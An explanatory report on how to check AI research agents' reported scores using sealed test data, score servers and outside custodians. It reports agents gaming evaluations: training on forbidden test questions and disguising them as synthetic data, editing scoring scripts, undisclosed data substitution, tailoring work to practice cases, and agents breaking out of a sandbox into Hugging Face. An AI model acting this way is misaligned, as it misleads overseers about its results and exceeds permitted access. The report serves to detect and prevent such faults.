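# Checking AI-generated research on data and tasks the agent never saw

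## Why an agent's reported score needs an outside check

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, and reports results with little human help. Most such agents work on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The field suits them because the whole experiment runs on a computer and produces a numerical result.

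An agent might be asked to improve a model that tells diseased leaves from healthy ones in photographs. It proposes a change, such as a different way of cropping the pictures, and writes the code. It then trains the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers fit a set of labelled photographs. It scores the trained model on other labelled photographs, compares the score with earlier ones, and keeps or drops the change before proposing another. The agent can repeat this loop quickly, since coding agents can now finish in minutes analyses that used to take weeks, according to *Inference after coding agents* (2026). When time runs out, the agent writes up the best version it found, with its score.

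The photographs are split into three sets. Training data are the examples that the model learns from. Search data, often called a validation set or a development set, are the examples whose scores the agent sees and tries to raise as it works. Sealed data, also known as sequestered data, are test examples that the agent cannot read and gets no score from until its method, code and settings are frozen. A farmer who wants to use the leaf model needs it to work on leaves that nobody has photographed yet. The search score is a poor guide to how well it will do that, because the agent spent the entire run trying to raise that score. The sealed score is a better guide because it didn't influence anything the agent did.

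### How a score goes wrong

The best-documented fault is leakage, where information about the test examples or their answers reaches the training or selection of a method. If one photograph of a leaf is in the training set and another photograph of the same leaf is in the test set, the model can identify the disease by recognising the leaf. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recounts Barz and Denzler's finding that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a widely used set of small labelled pictures, duplicate training images, and that removing the duplicates changes the ranking of models. Leakage can also come through selection. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws planted in experiment designs, includes a design that tunes its hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning speed, that training does not adjust) on the test set.

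*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much five kinds of leakage raised scores on eight tabular datasets. It used ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Duplicates added 1.52 percentage points on average. Choosing the input columns using answers from the whole dataset added 1.93. Target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome for that category, added 2.42 when the averages included the test rows. The intervals are wide because there were only eight datasets (0.62 to 4.89 for target encoding). A claim to beat an earlier method can rest on a gain of only a point or two.

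Human researchers make the same mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 published papers in 17 fields in which leakage had invalidated the results, and their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026).

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the answers without the ability or method under study. If a laboratory photographed all the diseased leaves on a white bench and a farmer photographed the healthy ones in the field, a model can score very well by looking at the background. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* documents a medical case in public brain-tumour scans, using a "header-only" probe that measures how accurate a classifier can be without seeing any anatomy. It concluded that the benchmark rewards the shortcut, not memorised images. The scans also had duplicate contamination an order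 of magnitude worse than CIFAR-100's, yet removing the duplicates did not change the score. A reviewer who removed them and saw the score hold would have been wrongly reassured.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next experiment from earlier scores on the same data. The agent can do this without ever seeing the answers. The leaf agent tries a cropping rule, sees the score rise by half a point on its 500 search photographs, and builds the next rule on that one. After two hundred rounds, it may have a model that fits those 500 photographs better than it fits other photographs of leaves.

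An agent can overstate a method's performance without a chain of choices, just by reporting its luckiest run. A model's internal numbers start out random, so the same training code run twenty times might score anywhere from 81% to 84%. Reporting only the 84% would mislead readers about how well the method usually performs, even though one run did reach that score. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, even if the method doesn't improve.

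Any of these faults can occur without an error message. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) points out that a data-science task can run to the end and give a plausible result based on flawed assumptions.

### Two systems that saw their own test results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how these faults enter an agent's loop. It tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research task and produce a finished paper. The researchers invented the task so that the systems' language models could not have seen it before. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected.

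One experiment tested whether two AI systems peeked at the test answers. Without telling the systems, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all the data or only in the validation and test sets. An honest method should then reach at most 80% or 70% accuracy on the test set, so a much higher score would be a sign of leakage. Neither system peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 still reported 97% or more in four of its twenty runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with synthetic data it had generated. The finished papers sometimes did not disclose this.

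The second experiment concerned the internal reward, the mechanism each system uses to pick the experiment to build on and report. In both systems this mechanism had access to test results. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from a project and ranked them by their training and validation scores, with test scores in the same order. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. A reward that ignored the test set would choose as before. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

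| System | Chose the best candidate by validation: original test scores | Chose the best: reversed test scores | Chose the worst candidate by validation: original test scores | Chose the worst: reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the weakest candidate to choosing it about half the time. In effect, it was using its test set to search, so a score on that set no longer estimates performance on new examples. The reversal is artificial, because in ordinary runs the candidate with the best validation score will usually have a good test score too. The experiment therefore shows that test results affect the choice, but not how many points this adds to a typical reported score. It also covers only two systems, both running on models from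 2025 or earlier.

### Newer agents, larger overestimates

*OWE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long engineering tasks and grades the results on hidden tests, suggests that better models still overestimate their own performance. During the run, agents estimated their hidden-test performance 25 points too high. On tasks where agents knew their development scores (called search scores here), they still overestimated by 18.5 points, close to the 20.4-point gap between development and hidden scores on those tasks. The agents seem to have more or less assumed that their hidden scores would match their search scores.

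Some of the difference came from agents tailoring their work to the practice cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language. It sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, and measured speed only on those programs. Google's Argon added database shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data.

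The trouble arose even though agents already ran many checks of their own. In the tasks of turning drawings and scans into solid models, 92% of the final pipelines compared the solid with the input. *OWE-Bench* then gave finished runs on two tasks another hour of work. Some agents got a neutral instruction, and others were told to check every change against the current submission and keep the original if nothing validated as better. The second group resubmitted their work unchanged more often (18% against 3%) but scored no better (a difference of -0.1 points, with a 95% interval from -1.8 to 1.7). In nearly nine of ten continuations that ended worse than they began, the development score had held or risen, so those agents had no sign from inside the run that they were doing damage.

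Engineering tasks differ from machine-learning research, but a similar pattern appears when agents build predictive models. *LeakBench* (2026) had agents choose the variables for clinical models, then audited the choices for leakage, the use of information that a doctor would not yet have when the prediction is due. On hospital records covering 430,731 admissions, agents picked late laboratory measurements and length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The agents with the highest apparent scores failed the audit. Two of them were optimisers, one adding variables step by step to maximise the validation score and the other an automated model-builder. Leakage therefore doesn't require anything like an intention to cheat, because a leaking variable is the best variable by the measure the agent is trying to raise. All four language models that *LeakBench* ran locally also leaked,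 whether or not the prompt pressed them for accuracy. In one comparison, the apparent score was 0.28 and the leakage-free score was 0.14, on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which judges agents by the logs of how they handled evidence, reports the lowest figure, with only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claim being real. That figure depends on the benchmark's own method of deciding what counts as real, and it may not hold for every agent and task.

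### What an outside check tests

One response is to read the agent's work more carefully. Luo and colleagues tried this with an AI classifier, which looked for four kinds of fault in sets of 200 projects, half of them faulty. With only the finished paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. For leakage alone, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, though the researchers had planted the leaks by hand and natural ones may be harder to find.

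Logs are worth demanding, but they are a weak guarantee. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI auditors to compare research reports with the records behind them. One report left out a warning that the same validation set had been used both to select the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments. An agent's own restraint doesn't replace an outside check either. Coding agents sometimes refuse to try analysis after analysis until one looks significant, but *Inference after coding agents* argues that such self-correction gives no statistical guarantee.

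Three outside checks work without anyone having to spot the fault. A score server is a separate program that holds the answers, scores what the agent submits and returns only the result. The agent can't read the answers, though it can still learn from repeated scores. In a sealed test, the agent's work is frozen, and then a custodian (the person or body that holds the sealed data and runs the scoring) scores it on data that has never given the agent any feedback. The gap is the search score minus the sealed score for the same finished work, and a large gap suggests adaptive reuse, a lucky run or leakage from the search data. A fresh-task retest runs the frozen method on a dataset, task or model that played no part in finding it. It can expose a shortcut that a sealed test would miss, since sealed leaf photographs from the same white bench have the same giveaway background. Similarly, if the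 sealed hospital records also include length of stay, the sealed score will be inflated along with the search score.

The right check depends on what the agent claims. The narrowest claim is a model's score on one dataset, such as 84% on a set of leaves. A sealed test checks that claim directly, as long as the sealed examples are clean.

A claim that a method works in general needs further testing on new tasks, and someone other than the agent should choose them. When Luo and colleagues offered The AI Scientist v2 twenty datasets along with the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its picks came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when they withheld the scores. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, which is also a poor way to find out where a method fails.

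Mechanism claims, which state why a method works or what process produced the data, can be false even when the score is exactly what one hoped for. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on the model MiniMax M3 whose task came from a published study on classifying electrical pulses. The agent made its own synthetic pulses, giving each class its own range of values in a formula for the pulse's rise and decay, and added noise. One step of its pipeline then fitted the same formula to each noisy pulse, which recovered the values that defined the classes and so gave the classifier the answer. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the 28.8-point gain the study reported, and the agent concluded that the input representation mattered most. More pulses from the same generator would have given the same jump, even if a custodian had carefully kept them from the agent.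 To test the conclusion, someone would have to run the method on pulses that the agent's formula did not generate.

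## Choosing which data to withhold, and how much

If the sealed data and the search data share a fault, testing on the sealed data cannot reveal it, so deciding what to withhold starts with the fault one hopes to catch.

| Sealed data | In the leaf example | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same dataset | A fifth of the photographs, picked by lot | Fitting to individual search photographs; lucky runs | Every shortcut in the collection |
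| New dataset in the same domain | Photographs from another laboratory | Shortcuts peculiar to the first collection | Shortcuts common to both collections |
| New task format | The model marks the diseased patch instead of naming the disease | Methods tuned to one kind of question | Shortcuts that work in either format |
| Private twin of a public test | New photographs taken by the public test's recipe | Memorised public test examples | Shortcuts that come with the recipe |
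| Data from after the agent's training cutoff | Next season's leaves | Answers learned in training | Old patterns in new examples |
| Unpublished material | Photographs that a seed company never released | Answers learned in training | Published sources that give the answers away |

### Why a random split is weak

The easiest choice is a random split, in which the custodian shuffles the photographs and sets some aside before the agent starts. If the agent's model has memorized individual search photographs, it will do worse on the withheld ones. But the white benches appear on both sides of the split, so the test won't detect the background shortcut.

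Training and held-out data can share a pattern that is hard to see. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, to find alien signals in radio-telescope recordings. The organisers added artificial signals to real recordings and matched the averages. But their code stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings, and the tiny difference was enough to tell recordings with an added signal from those without. Any random split of the files would have put the same giveaway in both the training and held-out data.

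One easy improvement is to split by source, for example by withholding every photograph from certain farms. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a Kaggle contest to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The test data included rules absent from the training data, so the solution shown in the paper held out one rule at a time for validation. Sculley and colleagues would go further and exclude any test example that closely resembles something the model has already seen.

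In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how little a random split can reveal. They took two small language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) and trained them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Some copies trained on a benchmark's training questions and others on its test questions. On four benchmarks, training on the test questions gained less than one point over training on the training questions. The larger model scored 74.04% on a mathematics test after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions, so a custodian comparing the two scores could not have told which copy had trained on the test.

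The same experiment gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning taught a general skill instead of particular answers, in which case there would have been nothing to catch. When the researchers trained the models to copy question-and-answer pairs, the larger model scored 23.6% after honest training and 64.2% after training on the test, a gap any custodian would notice. But the average score after reinforcement learning hid the fact that models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Chen and colleagues recommend sealed tests that separate levels of difficulty and include unfamiliar kinds of problem.

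### Answers the agent met in training

Even if a file is hidden from a research agent's workspace, the agent's language model may have been trained on the public dataset from which the custodian cut the sealed part. MLE-bench, a widely used test of research agents, has this problem because it makes its sealed sets by splitting the public training data of 75 Kaggle competitions, as *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* explains. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail.

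Developers of research agents acknowledge the risk. *AgentGA* (2026) concedes that its underlying models may have seen task descriptions, discussions of leaks and even full solutions for some of the competitions it uses, and that nobody has measured the effect on its comparisons. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023 and adds two tasks from recent competitions.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's code with 1,350 public solutions to the same 30 competitions, making 924,750 pairs, and its similarity check flagged none as copied. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence against the use of remembered ideas, such as which columns to combine, because an agent can write those in fresh code.

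A hidden scoring program can still end up in a model's training. Schaeffer and Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with hidden tests. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appear only in those tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro and found possible hidden rules in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. On a task that asks for a four-part harmony, the output listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. The model might have guessed these, since music textbooks print the usual ranges. Guessing is a poorer explanation for another of Schaeffer and Räuker's findings, that the model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task file to contradict it.

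### GSM1k, a private twin

A private test set built to resemble a public one can show how much of a public score comes from this kind of exposure. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) built to imitate GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from any language model. A second person then solved each problem, and the team discarded those where the two answers disagreed. After a further audit and a step that matched the size of the answers, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

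A twin test set is useful only if it is as hard as the original, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Other people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in fifteen minutes. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the most worth copying, because those models cannot have seen the public test.

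Newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM8K's twin. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time barely dropped. Memorisation explained only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but one of the largest drops came from a model that didn't assign it an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on material derived from GSM8K's solutions or similar ones. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only repeat memorised answers.

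Later models show much more direct signs of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. It counted another test example as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test in this way, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In one HumanEval problem it copied the original's typing error, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval. Because models differ so much, a custodian has to check the particular model that the agent runs on. A low figure doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

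*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculated the scores with every leaked example marked wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. The new score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, just as Phi-2 solved new ones.

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, now lists a test file. Anyone using GSM1k as withheld data today has to assume that newer models may have trained on it.

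### New data can still have old answers

Testing an agent on data collected after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, works only if the answers are new as well. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to predict which gene causes a disease. Even if someone wrote the question last week, the model can recall the answer if a laboratory found the gene before the cutoff. Next season's leaves are safer, since nobody could have diagnosed them before they grew.

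Unpublished material has a similar weakness. A company may keep its test questions private but have written them from published medical case reports that the model has read. Angulo and colleagues argue that such a test is contaminated from its creation. They distinguish five ways for answers to reach a model: through the test item, its source documents, a later event that settled the answer, a familiar pattern, or a search during the test. Keeping the test set private blocks only the first of these. The custodian of unpublished data therefore needs to ask where the questions came from and who has described them. Sculley and colleagues recount that a research paper had included a graph and summary figures of the test data for a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, and a few teams used them.

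New examples can also follow a pattern the agent already knows, and changing the task is a better test for that. MaxxBench consists of 89 coding tasks made by altering the requirements or starting code of public tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so testing a model that had never seen the originals would help show how much of the drop came from familiarity. Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose the alterations, such as new names or numbers, before scoring and report the scores on both versions.

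### How many examples

Suppose the leaf method scores about 80% and the custodian wants to know whether its true accuracy on sealed photographs is 2 points lower than on search photographs. Two formulas from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, are enough to work out how many photographs this takes. Each photograph counts as right or wrong. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

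SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of photographs. For two scores on different photographs, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

With 200 photographs on each side, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4 points. At the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 7.8 points. If there were no true gap, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But a true gap of exactly 7.8 points would be detected only half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected (80% power), the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total, which is about 11 points.

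Turning the sum round gives the number needed on each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the gap to detect, as a fraction. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.02, n = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 6,300.

| Examples on each side | Smallest true gap with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 200 | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 | 3.5 points |
| 6,300 | 2.0 points |

Halving the gap you want to detect quadruples the number of photographs you need, so detecting a 1-point gap takes about 25,000 photographs in each set. A sealed set of 200 will reveal a collapse in the agent's score, but a small measured gap on that set doesn't rule out that the original score was inflated.

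This calculation assumes both scores are near 80%. At 50% accuracy, detecting the same 2-point gap takes about 9,800 photographs in each set, and at 95% about 1,900. The calculation also assumes the two sets are equally hard, which is reasonable for a random split but doubtful for a new dataset. The sets can differ in size. If the search set is so large that its chance error is close to zero, about 3,100 sealed photographs are enough, but adding more search data cannot reduce that number further.

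The assumption that most often fails is that the examples are independent. Ten photographs of one plant give the custodian less information than ten photographs of ten plants. Miller found that allowing for related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, made the standard error 3.05 times larger on one reading test and 1.10 times larger on another. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error takes nine times as many examples, so the custodian should consider the number of plants before the number of photographs.

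Comparing two methods on the same sealed photographs takes fewer examples, because both methods tend to make errors on the same photographs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that such a test has more power when the two methods agree more often. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores reduces the 2-point case to about 3,100 photographs in total. Close comparisons can still need more examples than are available. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten were too close to separate at the same 5% level and 80% power.

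If the method's answers vary between runs, as language models' answers do, the custodian can also run it several times on each example. In Miller's worked case, a second answer per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions reduces it.

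### A second reserve

Once an agent or its developers have acted on a score from a sealed set, the set becomes search data for their next attempt. The questions may also leak, so a careful custodian keeps a second reserve that has never been used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of finished GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked through the model providers that had received them.

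Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, planned for this on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions, divided into three parts:

- 498 public questions, which anyone may use for development.
- 500 sealed questions, which decide the ranking of models.
- 672 questions in reserve, to replace the sealed set if it leaks.

The sealed part has 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 fields of law, with the same mix of amended and repealed law as the whole field. The public part is built the same way, and none of its questions overlap with the sealed ones. The team ran 13 models on both parts. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model's two scores differed by 0.05 on average and by 0.16 at most. If a new model does much better on the public part, it probably trained on that part. But the comparison cannot detect a model that trained on the original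 court decisions, because that would raise both scores.

The rule for opening the reserve is harder to settle. Sculley and colleagues would treat test data as leaked once someone sends it to a model over the internet. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 13 models available only through their providers' servers, so by that standard the ranking itself leaked their sealed set. Zhang and colleagues thought that providers typically don't train on such data. The choice of rule depends partly on who holds the data and on what terms.

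A reserve also has to be able to replace the sealed set. The 672 questions are what remained after the team drew the other two parts. Securities and finance started with only 56 questions, so two draws of nearly 30 would leave little or nothing there for a new sealed set. It is safer to draw the reserve at the start, the same way as the sealed set, and to make it just as large.

Splitting the withheld data into two sealed sets reduces precision only modestly. If a custodian withholds 6,000 independent photographs as one sealed set, and the search set has another 6,000, the custodian can detect a true gap of about 2.0 points between search and sealed accuracy when accuracy is 80%. With two sealed sets of 3,000, the custodian can detect a gap of about 2.5 points on each and has a second test available.

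## Where the data is kept and who keeps it

Setting aside 6,000 photographs for testing doesn't ensure that they stay unseen if the agent can open the folder that holds them. A custodian can tell the agent to leave the folder alone, have the operating system block access, move the photographs to a score server, give them to an outsider, or test on photographs that haven't been taken yet. Roughly, each option is safer than the one before it but takes more work.

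### Telling the agent not to look

An agent can break a rule even when it has clearly understood it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each research agent ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and unrestricted web access to improve a small language model's score on a public benchmark. Four small models and seven benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, made 28 pairings, and the leading agents attempted each pairing three times. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions, but nothing stopped an agent from downloading them from the web. Another language model read each agent's code and data, and any run it flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score.

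Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote a filter with more than 70 function names to keep HumanEval problems out of its training data. But when Rank and colleagues added more agents, the audit raised 23 flags for training on test material across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval.

Some of the copying was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was overfitting. Other cases were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 presented test problems as synthetic examples, and in one script it added "_custom" to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Kimi K2.5 read a health benchmark's grading criteria and wrote training examples to match them. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public collection that contains problems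 derived from HumanEval, which a careful human researcher could do by accident.

Confusion and forgetting explain a few violations. The test questions of BFCL, which measures how well a model calls software functions, are on Hugging Face in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four small models on them. In another run, the same agent noted that the rules barred it from generating training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

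They also take Opus 4.6's record as a sign that more capable agents break more rules, because it had both the highest average score and the most flags. That seems too strong, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6% against Opus's 23.2%, and no flags. The auditing model can also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules, so the true number of violations could be higher or lower.

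Locking the agents' own files would have prevented almost none of this, because the answers were public. Cutting off web access would have worked better, but the agents also found their legitimate training data there. When an agent needs the web to do its job, the custodian has to use test questions that aren't online.

### Locking the data and the scoring code

Even with a private test set, a custodian must protect both the data and the program that computes the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when only one is protected. In each run, an agent received a fresh folder with a training script, a scoring script and the data, and could edit any file in it. The tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying the small images in CIFAR-10, and labeling sentences as positive or negative.

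The scoring lock computed the score with a clean copy of the scoring script from outside the folder, so the agent's changes to the script had no effect. The data lock blocked the training script from opening the test files. Atinafu and Cohen ran the tasks with neither lock, with each lock alone and with both. For each of two language models, they did 120 runs per condition in which a scripted attacker tried both to change the score and to read the test data, and another 240 in which ordinary agents were told only to improve the score.

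| Locks in place | Scripted attacker changed the reported score | Scripted attacker trained with test data | Ordinary agents changed the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring code only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Data only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the scoring code was locked but the data was open, the untampered scorer correctly scored a model that had already seen the answers. A leaf project would have this problem if it set up a score server but left an old copy of the labels on the agent's machine. When the data was locked but the scoring code was open, the attacker wrote its own score without ever seeing the test.

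The design almost guarantees the scripted results, since the attacker tried exactly the two things that the locks block. The results are good evidence that neither lock stops the attack the other is meant to stop, but they don't show how often a real agent would try either attack. The ordinary agents give only weak evidence of that. With both language models, they edited the scoring script exactly half the time, and there were two agent designs, so perhaps one design always edited it and the other never did. None of them opened the test files during training, but this gives a custodian little reassurance, because both language models were small (TinyLlama and an early Qwen model) and the much stronger agents in *PostTrainBench* did use test data.

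Together, the locks added about 2% to the typical running time when the agent changed nothing. Locking the scoring code added 25–31% with ordinary agents, which edit and rerun more. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control that made no edits. With nothing locked, its reported score still differed from the clean one in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They counted these mismatches as inconclusive. It makes sense for anyone auditing an agent to do the same, and to check the file changes and access logs before making an accusation.

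Their data lock worked inside the same program as the experiment, and they warn that it can miss a file that the agent opens through a second program. The operating system can provide a stronger lock by running the agent under an account with no permission to read the sealed files, or inside a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and limited connections. Sandboxes can fail too, as when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A custodian should therefore guard the scoring program as closely as the labels, and keep both off any machine that the agent uses.

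### Score servers and outsiders

A score server keeps the answers and the scoring code on a separate machine, which provides both of the locks Atinafu and Cohen describe. How well it protects the answers and code depends on what the agent sends to the server.

In many contests the organiser releases the test inputs without their labels, and participants send back predictions. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, a paper on how to run a contest on that task, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out that participants can then guess the labels. This matters more when the participant is an AI agent. Given 6,000 unlabelled leaf photographs, it could have an image model label them all and add them to its training data. Its model would then be adapted to the test photographs even though nobody had leaked the labels.

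The safer arrangement is for the agent to send its finished model and code to the server, which runs them on photographs the agent never receives. Kaggle does this in its code competitions, where submissions run on an isolated machine with no network access, according to Sculley and colleagues. The network ban is essential because submitted code has to read the sealed photographs and could otherwise send them out. Under either arrangement, every returned score still reveals a little about the test set.

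If the agent's developers run the server, they can look at the answers, or score ten versions and report only one. Cioppa and colleagues want an independent body, such as a regulator, a contest organiser or a scientific consortium, to hold the most sensitive test data, which they call a "golden sample". The holder would be allowed to use it only to produce scores and could never release it, even after the evaluation. Users can then trust the score, since the developers could not fit their method to the test data. But developers have little idea beforehand how their method will do, and somebody has to pay for collecting and labelling data that nobody else may inspect.

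### Answers that nobody has yet

An outside custodian can still suffer a break-in or a careless employee. An answer that doesn't exist yet is safe from both.

Sculley and colleagues describe CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest in which 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do. Scientists knew the proteins' sequences but had not yet worked out their functions in the laboratory. Kaggle closed the contest, waited some months, and scored the predictions on the functions that laboratories published in the meantime. The Konwinski Prize organisers freeze each submitted coding system for three months, then test it on GitHub issues (reports of faults and requests for changes in software projects) filed during the wait. The leaf custodian could similarly freeze the model in spring and score it on that autumn's leaves.

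A custodian who depends on future data has to wait for it and also gives up control over what the test contains. CAFA 5 could score only the proteins whose functions somebody happened to publish, and laboratories don't choose proteins at random. The custodian also can't be sure of getting the 6,300 examples needed to detect a 2-point gap. If the autumn is dry and the fungus doesn't spread, there may be hardly any diseased leaves to photograph.

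In mathematics, unsolved problems allow a variant with no waiting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissions problems that nobody has solved, each with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. An agent can't find the solution in its training data or on a server. This works only where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and each problem can be used only once, because a solution takes it off the list. Epoch charges for access to the verifiers and commits to offering it on uniform terms, with no exclusive access for anyone, according to its *FrontierMath* page on these open problems. It had learned from its main benchmark why such a commitment was worth making.

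### What custodians let out

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, most of them private. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them.

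In reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But even without training on the questions, a developer who can read them can choose training data that resembles them or pick the version of a model that does best on them.

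The 50 questions OpenAI can't see are the real safeguard, but there are too few of them to reveal a small advantage on the 250 it can see. If a model solves about half the questions and the two groups are equally hard, the true gap in its scores would have to be about 22 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detection.

ARC Prize, which runs contests on abstract visual puzzles, keeps two hidden sets because it wants to test models that run only on their owners' servers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which commercial models have seen during testing, and 100 private ones for programs that run without outside help. ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree to keep no data, but it still treats the semi-private set as exposed. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the benchmark has 120 puzzles in each set.

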